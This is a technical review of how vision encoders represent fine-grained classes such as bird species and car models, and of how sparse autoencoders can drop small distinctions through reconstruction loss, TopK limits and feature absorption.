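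DINOv2 scored only 65.9% on make and 66.5% on model, even though it scored 95.3% on broad types such as car and motorcycle. This seems inconsistent with Stanford Cars, where DINOv2 and DINOv3 score almost the same. The difference may arise because Delazeri and colleagues used smaller versions of both encoders and worse images. They also trained every probe with the same learning rate and penalty, which may not have suited DINOv2's embeddings. DINOv3 may also be better at recognizing badges, and a legible badge would identify the make. On a large set of logos, Siméoni and colleagues measured 52.9% for DINOv2 and 86.0% for DINOv3. Delazeri and colleagues didn't test whether badges explain the gap, and they decline to attribute it to DINOv3's training objective alone.

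They also tested Depth Anything v2, which builds on DINOv2 but learns to estimate how far each part of a scene is from the camera. It matched DINOv2 on vehicle type, at 95.0%, but fell behind on make, at 56.6%. Replacing the linear probe with one that had a hidden layer raised its accuracy to 67.8% on make and from 64.4% to 72.4% on model, so its embeddings contained information about the vehicles that the linear probe could not extract. DINOv3 did slightly worse with the nonlinear probe than with the linear one.

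Plankton species may differ only by a small spine or faint internal bands. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, on unlabeled plankton images. To get an embedding, they added a little noise to an image, ran the network and averaged one layer's activations over the image. A linear probe on these embeddings reached 92.4% on 70 classes with 500 images each, not far behind the 95.1% of the best network they trained with labels.

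Of 108 combinations of layer and noise level, an early decoder layer with a 16 × 16 grid at noise step 25 of 1,000 gave the highest accuracy. Later layers had a higher resolution but gave lower accuracy, so higher resolution doesn't guarantee better separation of fine classes. Better image generation doesn't guarantee it either, because when the diffusion model overfitted, probe accuracy fell to 88.1% even though the generated images kept improving by the usual measure.

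Two image-only baselines did worse. DINOv3 scored 80.3%, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, scored 84.7%. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues started both from ImageNet weights and continued training them on plankton, so these scores don't describe the encoders as released. Something may also have gone wrong with DINOv3. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, averaged 0.61 across classes, while a small classifier on hand-designed edge features got 0.72. The result is therefore weak evidence that DINOv3 features can't support fine distinctions, though it is good evidence that diffusion features can.

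### How the training objective affects fine detail

DINOv3 trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network. The student receives two large and eight small crops of each image, while the teacher receives only the large ones. To match the teacher's output for a whole woodpecker from a crop of its tail, the student has to represent what the tail reveals about the bird. This favours features that distinguish the species, but also features of the individual bird, the branch and the light, because every crop shares them. Representing a tiny mark helps less if nothing else in the image predicts it.

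This account fits DINOv3's success at finding photographs of the same object, but the objective can't be the whole explanation. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 and a similar objective, yet it scores 13.5 points lower on CUB-200 and 15.7 points lower on iNaturalist 2021, while the two models score about the same on cars and aircraft. Web-DINO was trained on a different collection of web images, which may have taught it less about species, but the training recipes also differ in other ways.

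When an encoder is trained on captions, the loss depends on an image's embedding only through its similarity to text vectors. Separating the two woodpeckers doesn't reduce the loss if both are always captioned "a woodpecker on a tree", but it can if the captions name the species. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on cars and trails it by seven points on iNaturalist 2021, as one would expect if web captions name car models more often than species. *DINOv2* (2023) likewise describes its classification benchmarks, which include cars and aircraft, as favourable to text-guided training. However, none of these comparisons kept the images fixed and changed only the captions. Gu and colleagues changed both when they turned CLIP into BioCLIP 2.

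Their most controlled test used one collection of 10 million images and one encoder design. Training with taxonomic names as text gave better results on every benchmark than training an ordinary classifier with a separate label for each class. How the labels enter the loss therefore matters, even when the images and classes are the same.

Kargın's comparison of 13 encoders is broader but less controlled. MAE, which is trained to predict missing pixels, identified 46.8% of the statues. EVA-02, which is trained to predict a CLIP model's features for hidden patches, identified 84.5%. An encoder trained on ImageNet labels reached 89.4%. Kargın calls the differences between objectives descriptive, since the training data also vary and each objective has only one to three encoders. Some of CLIP's deficit comes from its patch size rather than its language training, since reducing the patches from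 32 to 16 pixels raised accuracy from 82.9% to 87.7%.

Training on class labels could also remove distinctions within a class. Ordinary classifiers can reach a state called neural collapse, in which all images of a class end up with nearly the same embedding. Embeddings trained on species labels would then lose the difference between males and females. Gu and colleagues tested this on 81 bird species whose sexes look different. As they increased the training set from 1 million to 214 million images, classifiers got better at telling males from females. A species classifier trained only on females also got better at recognising males of those species.

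Their explanation starts with an image embedding $\mu_s + \delta$, where $\mu_s$ is the text vector of species $s$ and $\delta$ is a small deviation, such as male plumage. Once training has separated the species well, the deviation changes the loss by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\delta^\top\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top - \mu_s\mu_s^\top\Big)\delta$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that scales the similarities and $w_k$ is large only for species whose text vectors resemble that of $s$. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to all the text vectors, this is zero, and the loss has no reason to remove the plumage difference. With 952,000 taxa and 768 dimensions, hardly any direction can be perpendicular to all of them. But dissimilar species have tiny weights, so it may be enough for $\delta$ to avoid the directions that separate $s$ from its lookalikes.

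The argument explains why the difference between the sexes can survive, but not why it should become easier to detect, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved. They measured detectability by dividing the squared distance between the male and female means by the sum of the variances, a measure related to d′. As the training set grew, the distance between the means shrank, but the spread within each sex shrank more. The sexes therefore became easier to separate, even though the difference between them became a smaller part of the embedding.

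## Why can an accurate reconstruction lose a small difference?

How well a classifier can separate two species depends on the distance between their means relative to the spread around them (d′), while an SAE's training loss depends on the absolute size of what it fails to reconstruct. If an encoder produced values a tenth as large along one direction, d′ for that direction would stay the same, but the squared error from leaving it out would be a hundredth as large. As Gu and colleagues' training set grew, the difference between male and female birds shrank but became easier to detect, so omitting it would have added less to an SAE's loss even as it became more useful for telling the sexes apart.

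Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe FVU as an average over directions, weighted by variance. They split it into two parts, but the same holds for any full set of perpendicular directions, because the squared length of the residual is the sum of its squared components:

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{FVU}_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction $i$, and $\text{FVU}_i$ is the fraction of the variance along that direction that is unexplained. The formula does not use class labels.

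### A beak with 0.29% of the variance

Take the woodpeckers whose means are 1 apart along the beak direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each species. The spread within the species contributes a variance of 0.04. The means lie 0.5 on either side of their midpoint, which adds 0.25 if both species are equally common, so the direction has a variance of 0.29. In general, it is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d'^2}{4}\right)$$

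If the total variance of the embeddings is 100, the beak direction accounts for 0.29% of it. An SAE that reconstructs everything else perfectly but replaces every beak value with the midpoint has an FVU of 0.0029, so it explains 99.71% of the variance. If the species differ only along the beak direction, d′ falls from 5 to 0 and the error rate rises from 0.6% to 50%.

### Principal components and Fisher's discriminant

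Statisticians knew about this problem long before SAEs existed. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the most variance, and these can be nearly perpendicular to the direction with the largest d′, which Fisher's discriminant finds.

The earlier example with brightness and beak length shows how much the direction with the most variance can differ from the direction that best separates two species. The two species' means differ by 1 on each entry, but the standard deviation is 2 for brightness and 0.2 for beak length. The first principal component points almost exactly along brightness and has 94% of the variance of the two entries, yet a classifier that uses only this component has an error rate of about 40%. Fisher's direction has 6.5% of the variance, and a classifier that uses it alone has an error rate of 0.6%.

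Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, extended the comparison to autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA gives the best compression into $K$ numbers. They added a loss term for predicting class labels from the same $K$ numbers. As the weight on reconstruction grows, the optimal solution moves continuously from ordinary least-squares regression on the labels to PCA. With two classes, least squares gives Fisher's direction, so their result connects Fisher's method to PCA.

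They also measured how well labels can be predicted from the directions that are best for reconstruction. On images without backgrounds, a few directions were enough. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes all worsened the match between reconstruction and classification. For instance, the match was worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which contains similar small photographs but has 10 classes instead of 100.

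In an experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a classifier trained on images that kept only the high-variance directions, with 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. Another classifier, trained on low-variance directions with only 20% of the pixel variance, reached 55%. The same study also compared pairs of autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error, where one of each pair was trained with an additional classification loss. At a given reconstruction error, accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

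These results are about pixels, whose variance comes largely from smooth patches of light and colour. An SAE reconstructs embeddings, in which the encoder has already reduced or removed some of that variation. The highest-variance directions in an embedding may well separate broad classes, such as birds and cars. The results are therefore a better guide to the risk of losing differences between fine classes than between broad ones.

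### Measured reconstruction errors

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch tokens from four families of encoders, using four random tokens from each ImageNet training image. One family, DeiT3, consists of vision transformers trained on class labels. The SAEs had 32 sparse features for every embedding dimension and about 30 active features per token. In the table, S, B, L and G stand for Small, Base, Large and Giant. Outlier tokens are patch tokens with exceptionally large values, which tend to occur in plain background areas.

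| Encoder | FVU, all tokens | FVU, outlier tokens | Cosine similarity, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.873 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel images | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.913 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.917 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.912 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.123 | 0.081 | 0.941 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.900 |
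| DeiT3-L | 0.170 | 0.096 | 0.930 |
| SigLIP 2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.948 |
| SigLIP 2-L | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.925 |
| SigLIP 2-G | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.918 |

Every encoder's FVU over all tokens is much larger than the 0.0029 that would come from losing the beak direction. An FVU of 0.030 could include the loss of ten directions with that much variance, and an FVU of 0.215 could include 74. The beak's variance of 0.29 out of 100 is invented, so these counts only illustrate that an FVU in this range can't rule out the loss of a fine distinction.

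FVU is also a poor way to compare encoders. DINOv2-B's FVU is less than a fifth of DeiT3-B's, but the cosine similarity between embeddings and reconstructions is nearly the same, at 0.911 and 0.900. At a similarity of 0.911, about 17% of a vector's squared length is missing even if the reconstruction has the ideal length. The gap in FVU probably comes from DINOv2's outlier tokens, which are so large that they make up much of its variance, and which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. A woodpecker's beak will usually be in an ordinary token, where the relative error is higher than the overall FVU.

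Delisle and Tan measured this effect in a middle layer of DINOv2-B, where the first principal component accounted for 96.2% of the variance of the patch tokens. Their SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013, but the FVU outside the first component was 0.343, about 26 times as high. The formula gives the same total, since the SAEs reconstructed the first component almost exactly and the other 3.8% of the variance contributes 0.038 × 0.343 = 0.013.

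Removing the first component before training lowered the error outside it only to 0.333. The low total error was therefore mostly due to a flaw in the measure, rather than evidence that the large component had used up the SAE's capacity. In versions of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of the outlier patches, the first component's share fell to about 4% and the gap nearly vanished.

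An SAE with a much lower FVU can still lose fine detail. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE with 8,192 features that explained 99.78% of the variance on test images, and concludes that its code preserves most of the information. If the total variance is 100, the unexplained part is 0.22. That is too small to include the whole beak direction, but it could include three directions at half the scale, each with means 0.5 apart, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a d′ of 5.

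### The limit on active features

TopK adds a further reason to drop small marks. Suppose the decoder directions $d_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and let $c_i = d_i^\top(x - b_{\text{pre}})$ be the coefficient of each. If the SAE keeps only the features in a set $S$, the squared error is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \|x - b_{\text{pre}}\|^2 - \sum_{i \in S} c_i^2$$

The reconstruction error is lowest when the code uses the $k$ features with the largest coefficients. The optimal code therefore omits a beak feature with a coefficient of 0.5 whenever $k$ other features have larger coefficients, even if the feature represents the beak perfectly. Replacing a background feature whose coefficient is 0.6 with the beak feature would increase the error by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11.

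Whether the reconstruction keeps the beak therefore depends on the rest of the photograph. With $k = 30$, a photograph of a woodpecker against a plain sky might have 20 coefficients above 0.5, which leaves room for the beak. A photograph of one among leaves and branches might have 40, so the reconstruction loses the beak. If the photographs are split evenly between these two backgrounds, the lowest possible error rate rises from 0.6% to about 25%.

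The same limit on active features can be more or less severe depending on the token. Chatzoudis and colleagues allowed 64 active features for the whole image in their SAEs on the [CLS] token of CLIP with 32-pixel patches, while Ro and colleagues allowed about 30 for each patch. A beak in a patch token competes for active features mainly with the other contents of its patch, although patch tokens also carry information from the rest of the image.

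A very large component can take up nearly all of the active features. In three language models, Delisle and Tan found that about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with extreme values pointed partly along the dominant direction. By contrast, Ro and colleagues' vision SAE used about seven features on average for DINOv2-B's outlier tokens, so the outliers didn't reduce the number of features available to other tokens.

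Making the dictionary larger does little to relax the limit. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied satellite image embeddings, found that reconstruction depended mainly on the number of active features. With 16 active features, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features changed the explained variance by less than 0.01. But 0.01 is more than three times the beak's share of the variance, so two SAEs with nearly equal explained variance could still differ in the fine distinctions they retain.

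Real decoder directions overlap, so a small mark can survive as part of a larger direction, such as one for a whole species. Overlap also means that the encoder may choose a worse set of features than a thorough search would. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on the language model Gemma 2 9B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced the encoder with a search algorithm that used the same number of active features. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by only 3 to 5%, so most of the error in those SAEs came from something other than the encoder's choice of features.

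### Rare classes

The loss is an average over training images, so a distinction affects it in proportion to how often it occurs. If the beak direction varies only among Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers, two of 200 equally common species, dropping it affects only 1% of the images and raises FVU by 0.000029. An SAE could lose a thousand such distinctions and add only 0.029 to its FVU, about the same as the lowest total in the table.

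An SAE has a limited number of features, so how often a feature would be active also affects whether the SAE learns it. A tree-bark feature active on 20% of the images would reduce the average error 20 times as much as a feature for these two woodpeckers, if both had the same typical coefficient. iNaturalist has far more images of some species than of others, which puts the rarest species at a further disadvantage.

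Evidence that frequency matters comes from language models. Templeton and colleagues, cited by Engels and colleagues, studied features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurred predicted whether an SAE learned it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts.

In vision, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a single SAE on CLIP embeddings from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200 together. CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, is by far the smallest of the three. The FVU was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB-200, so the shared SAE did worse on the bird photographs than guessing their mean embedding would have. SAEs trained on one dataset at a time had FVUs between 0.12 and 0.30.

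The SAE does seem to have reconstructed birds poorly, although part of the reason for its high FVU on them could be arithmetic. Bird embeddings resemble each other, so their variance is small, and dividing by a small variance gives a large FVU. The single-image version of FVU avoids this by dividing by the squared distance from the mean of the training data instead. Chatzoudis and colleagues set a threshold for it that 99% of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images fell below. Only 0.62% of the CUB-200 images fell below it, compared with 0.09% of FGVC-Aircraft images and 23% of flower photographs, neither of which the SAE had seen in training.

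The small number of birds in training is a plausible cause, but image quality could be another. CIFAR-100's images are only 32 pixels wide, so sharp photographs of any kind may have been unusual for this SAE.

### Large errors that do no harm

A high FVU doesn't prove that an SAE has lost a distinction. Suppose the SAE halves every embedding's deviation from the mean. FVU is then 0.25, far worse than in the beak example. But the gap between the species means along the beak direction and the standard deviation both halve, to 0.5 and 0.1, so d′ is still 5. In general, if an SAE multiplies every deviation from the mean by $a > 0$, FVU is $(1-a)^2$ and a retrained linear probe does as well as before.

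Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for language models, were about 10% too short. If that shrinkage were uniform, it would account for an FVU of only about 0.01. Shrinkage becomes harmful when it isn't uniform. For example, a ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.5 reduces a coefficient of 2.0 to 1.5 but one of 0.4 to zero.

An SAE can also omit a large direction that barely helps tell the classes apart. Dropping brightness in the two-entry example would add 4.25 to the squared error, nearly 15 times as much as dropping the beak, but d′ would fall only from 5.02 to 5.

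Ro and colleagues found something similar in CLIP. They shifted the crop of an image by one patch and looked for sparse features whose activations moved to different places. These features were active mainly on outlier tokens. Subtracting their contribution from the embeddings raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet in three CLIP models, from 74.8% to 75.5%, from 80.8% to 81.3% and from 80.7% to 82.1%. In the first two models, it also removed much of the outlier tokens' excess length. The gains are small and the test wasn't limited to fine classes, but removing a large component didn't lower accuracy.

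Results from language models point the same way:

- *ReSAE* (2026) removed part of each activation before training SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. Explained variance was lower, but the score of probes on a single sparse feature rose from 0.786 to 0.840.
- *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved reconstruction on Pythia-160m, while probes on the whole code scored 93.71%, compared with 93.69% before.
- Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B after rescaling the activations to make the variances of different directions more equal. Total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but the error outside the first principal component fell by 39%.

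The last result is the most relevant to small marks, because equalising the variances increases the reconstruction error caused by omitting a low-variance direction. But it doesn't show that any particular distinction was preserved. When Delisle and Tan instead removed the first component before training, the error in the rest of the activation fell by as much as a third, yet the average accuracy of probes on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

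### Structure in the residual

If an SAE always drops the beak direction $u$ and reconstructs everything else, its residual is $u\,u^\top(x - \mu)$. Random errors would be unpredictable, but this residual is a linear function of the embedding, so anyone who has the embedding can predict it exactly. If TopK drops the beak only in cluttered photographs, the residual also depends on which other features are active, so a linear prediction works less well.

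Engels and colleagues used this idea to study SAEs for two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Linear maps of the original vector explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the residual, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variance of its squared length. They take the first result as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Uniform shrinkage would also make the residual predictable, but the predicted residual would then point in nearly the same direction as the original vector, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

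Larger and smaller SAEs had high error on mostly the same pieces of text. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew with the number of active features fixed. New SAEs trained on the linearly predictable part left about 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for SAEs trained on the rest, and their features were about five percentage points more interpretable. The linearly predictable part therefore seems to contain more of the features that a larger SAE could still learn.

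The proportions could be very different for vision encoders, but the same method can be used. A researcher could train a probe to tell Hairy from Downy Woodpeckers using only the residual. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the SAE had left out at least part of the difference, but the reconstruction could still distinguish the species. For example, if an SAE halves every deviation from the mean, the residual contains the other half, and the two species have a d′ of 5 in both the reconstruction and the residual.

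## How does a sparse dictionary divide a general class into its subclasses?

An SAE that preserves the difference between similar species can encode it in several ways, some much easier to read than others. Take four gulls: the Herring, Ring-billed, California and Western Gull. Suppose that each species' embedding, after the SAE subtracts its offset, consists of a shared gull part of length 5 and a species mark of length 0.71, and that all five directions are perpendicular. Any two species are then a distance of 1 apart. Each of these dictionaries (sets of decoder directions) can reconstruct the four embeddings perfectly:

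| Dictionary | Features | Active per gull | Sum of active values | Code of a Herring Gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature plus marks | "gull" and four marks | 2 | 5.71 | "gull" at 5, "Herring mark" at 0.71 |
| One feature per species | four whole species | 1 | 5.05 | "Herring Gull" at 5.05 |
| General feature with gaps | "gull", two whole species (Herring, Ring-billed) and two marks (California, Western) | 1 or 2 | 5.05 or 5.71 | "Herring Gull" at 5.05, "gull" at 0 |

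All three codes identify the species, but some are more robust than others. If the background takes up all but one of the active features, the dictionary with marks gives all four gulls the same code. The dictionary with one feature per species still tells them all apart. The dictionary with gaps identifies Herring and Ring-billed Gulls but confuses California with Western Gulls.

The dictionaries rank differently for finding gulls in general. The dictionary with marks has a single feature that finds every gull. The dictionary with gaps has a "gull" feature that misses half of them, and the dictionary with one feature per species has no "gull" feature.

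### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE has several narrower features in place of a smaller SAE's single general feature, such as "gull". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that the part these narrower features share becomes part of each one's decoder direction.

Feature absorption produces the dictionary with gaps. The "gull" feature looks general because the images that activate it most strongly are all gulls, but it is inactive on gull species that have their own features.

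Composition merges properties that vary independently. If gulls of all four species can be flying, swimming or standing, an SAE could use four species features and three pose features, with two active per bird, or 12 combined features such as "flying Herring Gull", with one active per bird. This differs from splitting because a Herring Gull is always a gull but isn't always flying.

Sparsity favours all three effects. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the active values. For a general feature plus a mark, that sum is 5 + 0.71 = 5.71, while a single feature pointing along their sum has a value of only $\sqrt{5^2 + 0.71^2} = 5.05$. TopK has no such penalty, but replacing the two features with one whole-species feature frees an active feature for the rest of the image. Neither L1 nor TopK rewards a feature for applying to every gull.

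Absorption can also be partial. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes it as a gradual transfer that leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty. If a fraction $\delta$ of the gull part moves into the Herring Gull feature, the sum of the active values becomes

$$5(1-\delta) + \sqrt{(5\delta)^2 + 0.5}$$

This falls from 5.71 at $\delta = 0$ to 5.10 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 5.05 at $\delta = 1$. Most of the reduction therefore comes while the "gull" feature is still active but weaker. With TopK, a partial transfer gives no reduction, because both features still count as active.

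Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that a hierarchy among features is enough to cause the problem. They generated data from four perpendicular features and trained a four-feature SAE on it. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE feature for the more general one stopped activating when both were present, and the decoder direction for the specific one became the sum of the two true features' directions.

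They then found the same pattern in language models. One SAE feature for Gemma-2-2B was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The information about the initial S had moved into a component of that feature's direction, and after they removed the component, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, though their tests on real models covered only first letters.

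To find absorption in a vision SAE, a researcher could train a linear probe for gulls and look for images where the probe responds but the "gull" feature doesn't. If another active feature's decoder direction aligns with the probe, that feature has probably absorbed the gull component.

### Choosing between nearly parallel directions

In the dictionary with one feature per species, the directions for any two gulls have a cosine similarity of

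$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 0.5} \approx 0.98$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, a Herring Gull gets a score of 5.05 on its own feature and 4.95 on each of the other three. The right feature wins by only 0.10.

TopK can make few mistakes even when the margin is small, because it compares the features' scores and the shared part contributes equally to both sides. If the embeddings vary by 0.2 along each mark, the comparison between two species picks the wrong one 0.6% of the time, the same rate as for the best classifier with d′ = 5. But the weights have to be precise. If the Ring-billed feature gives 2% too much weight to the shared part, the two scores are equal on average, and about half of the Herring Gulls activate the wrong feature.

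Plain ReLU makes this dictionary harder to use, because each feature is active or inactive regardless of the others' scores. The Herring feature can be at 5.05 for Herring Gulls and at 0 for other gulls, however large the shared part is, only if it doesn't depend on the shared part and multiplies the mark by about seven. That increases the spread from 0.2 to 1.4 and adds about 2 to the squared error, whereas leaving out the mark would add only 0.5. A ReLU SAE might therefore reconstruct better with a general feature, even though its penalty would be higher.

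A single ReLU feature can't isolate every subclass. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a feature can isolate a finite set of examples only if a flat boundary separates them from everything else. Requiring several features to be active together can isolate some classes that a single feature can't, but not a class with other examples lying between its members. If dark-backed and pale-backed Herring Gulls lay on either side of another species, no such combination would isolate Herring Gulls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting doesn't always work, especially for separating a subclass from the rest of its class. A probe could still identify Herring Gulls by adding two features, one for each group.

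### What the best possible dictionary looks like

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines which features can coexist in a dictionary that minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty. The analysis ignores the encoder and assumes that every input gets the best possible code. No small change to an optimal dictionary can lower the loss, which restricts the pairs of features such a dictionary can contain.

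To apply the restriction to "gull" and "Herring mark", we first subtract the mark's average value from the mark and divide by that average, so that an absent mark becomes −1. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must then lie within the range of values that the rescaled mark takes when "gull" is inactive. The mark is always absent in that case, so the only value in the range is −1. The cosine would have to be 1, which would make the two features identical. A general feature with a separate mark is therefore never optimal under this objective, whatever the angle between them. By contrast, "gull" and "sand" can coexist if sand occurs just as strongly in photographs without gulls.

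Mutually exclusive features are stable. If at least half of the images contain none of the four gulls, a dictionary with one feature per species passes the test at any angle, even at a cosine of 0.98. Absorption is stable in the same way, because "Herring Gull" and "any other gull" never occur together. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a remainder category. In the gull example, the dictionary with gaps has only partly split the class, because the California and Western marks still depend on the "gull" feature.

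Splitting also doesn't naturally stop at the level of species. If an image activates two features, a new feature pointing along their sum can represent it just as accurately with a smaller penalty. With enough features, each distinct direction in the data, measured from the SAE's offset, gets its own feature. By Dorrell's test, another feature can lower the loss exactly when some input has a residual longer than $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. In a dictionary with a single gull feature, the penalty alone shortens the reconstruction by $\lambda$, so any mark the feature doesn't capture makes the residual longer than $\lambda$. Splitting can therefore lower the loss whenever gulls differ even slightly, whether in species, pose or lighting.

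Dorrell tested the restriction on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like the SAE's training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly where one feature had become a special case of another. An SAE trained on everyday photographs could show a similar change when applied to photographs of gulls. However, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they don't cover TopK SAEs.

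### Features with several dimensions

Gulls also vary in ways that don't form a short list, such as the shade of the back or the plumage at different ages. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) study this case in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a concept fills a region of a $D$-dimensional subspace, its vectors have length $t$, and the SAE can spend at most $k$ active features on it. If $k$ is smaller than $D$, the number of decoder directions needed to keep every error below a small $\varepsilon$ is at least

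$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

for some constant $C$. With $D = 4$ and $k = 1$, halving the permitted error makes this minimum eight times as large. With $k = 2$, it only doubles. With $k = 4$, four features reconstruct everything exactly and nothing has to split.

A sparse dictionary must therefore split a concept that varies continuously in more dimensions than it has active features. The theorem doesn't apply if there are only four fixed gull vectors, because four directions can represent them exactly, with one active feature for each vector.

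Even when enough features can be active, the L1 penalty favors adding extra directions. Two perpendicular features with value 1 each have a sum of 2, while a single diagonal feature can represent the same input with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with a moderate penalty, adding any such in-between direction lowers the average loss for inputs spread evenly over all directions of the subspace.

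Their alternative, SASA, gives each feature a small group of decoder directions instead of one. The encoder computes a short vector for each group, keeps the groups with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. A penalty also discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. For the gulls, one active group could represent "gull", and the position within the group could represent the species.

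Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three other SAE types on GPT-2, using the same number of decoder directions. For ten families of words, such as weekdays, colours and animals, they measured the share of each family's representation absorbed by features other than its main ones. This share averaged 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best alternative. They also tested whether the units that detected a family could identify the member, for example which weekday a text mentioned. One SASA group with six directions reached 86.2%, while up to six ordinary features reached at most 68.9%.

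This closely resembles identifying a gull's species from gull features, but it comes from a language model. SASA also preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well. Automatically written descriptions predicted the activity of its groups less well too, at 83.2% compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the other types.

### What trained dictionaries contain

Training may not find an optimal dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated data from 256 known directions in a 64-dimensional space. In up to 128 pairs of features, one could occur only with the other, as a Herring mark occurs only with a gull. He then trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and checked whether each true direction matched its own learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

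Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary. In each of the ten settings, at most 3.6% of the true features had a match on average, and typical best similarities were between 0.47 and 0.73. The codes had 12 to 28 times as many active features as the true codes. None of the SAEs merged a pair of features into one direction the way theory predicts for an ideal two-feature case. Training twice as long in one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 runs with a more common training method produced neither a full recovery nor a merge.

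These results show that low reconstruction error isn't evidence of correct features. SAEs can still find the correct ones, as Chanin and colleagues' SAE did when it recovered its four independent features. Plascencia's data had far more features than dimensions, with about eight active at once, and he didn't test TopK. Even his strict criterion would be too loose for fine classes. The four gull directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a Herring Gull feature would also count as a match for a Western Gull.

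Vision SAEs contain features at several levels of generality. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ReLU SAE with 12,288 features on DINOv2's [CLS] token at each of its 40 layers. For each feature, they found the smallest category in ImageNet's class tree that contained every class on which the feature was active. A feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes on which it was active.

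At layer 24, most features were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones. One exception was active on seven bird species, but its coverage was only 0.119, so the smallest category containing all seven had about 59 classes. The 90 features mentioned earlier, which match categories such as whales exactly and so have full coverage, come from layer 36. Olson and colleagues say in their discussion that early layers match the hierarchy better, but their results show the opposite.

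Full coverage is less impressive for small categories. ImageNet has only two whale classes, the orca and the grey whale, so a whale feature needs to be active on just those two. The measure also can't identify absorption. A dog feature that missed beagles because a beagle feature had absorbed them would have a coverage of 117/118, or 0.992, but so would one that missed them for some other reason.

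In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4 to study how general and specific features activate together. They linked a specific feature to a general one if the general one was usually active when the specific one was. In a TopK SAE on CLIP, about a third of the features belonged to hierarchies formed by these links, most of which had two levels.

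The links between general and specific features made sense, but the activations didn't follow them well. General features were often active without any of their specific ones, and the strengths of the two were poorly related. When both were active, a stronger specific feature tended to go with a weaker general one, as expected from the partial transfer in the gull example. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. SAEs with nested sparsity limits were more consistent but still had the problem. One of them grouped many kinds of birds, along with angels, under a bird feature and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. These categories are much broader than gull species.

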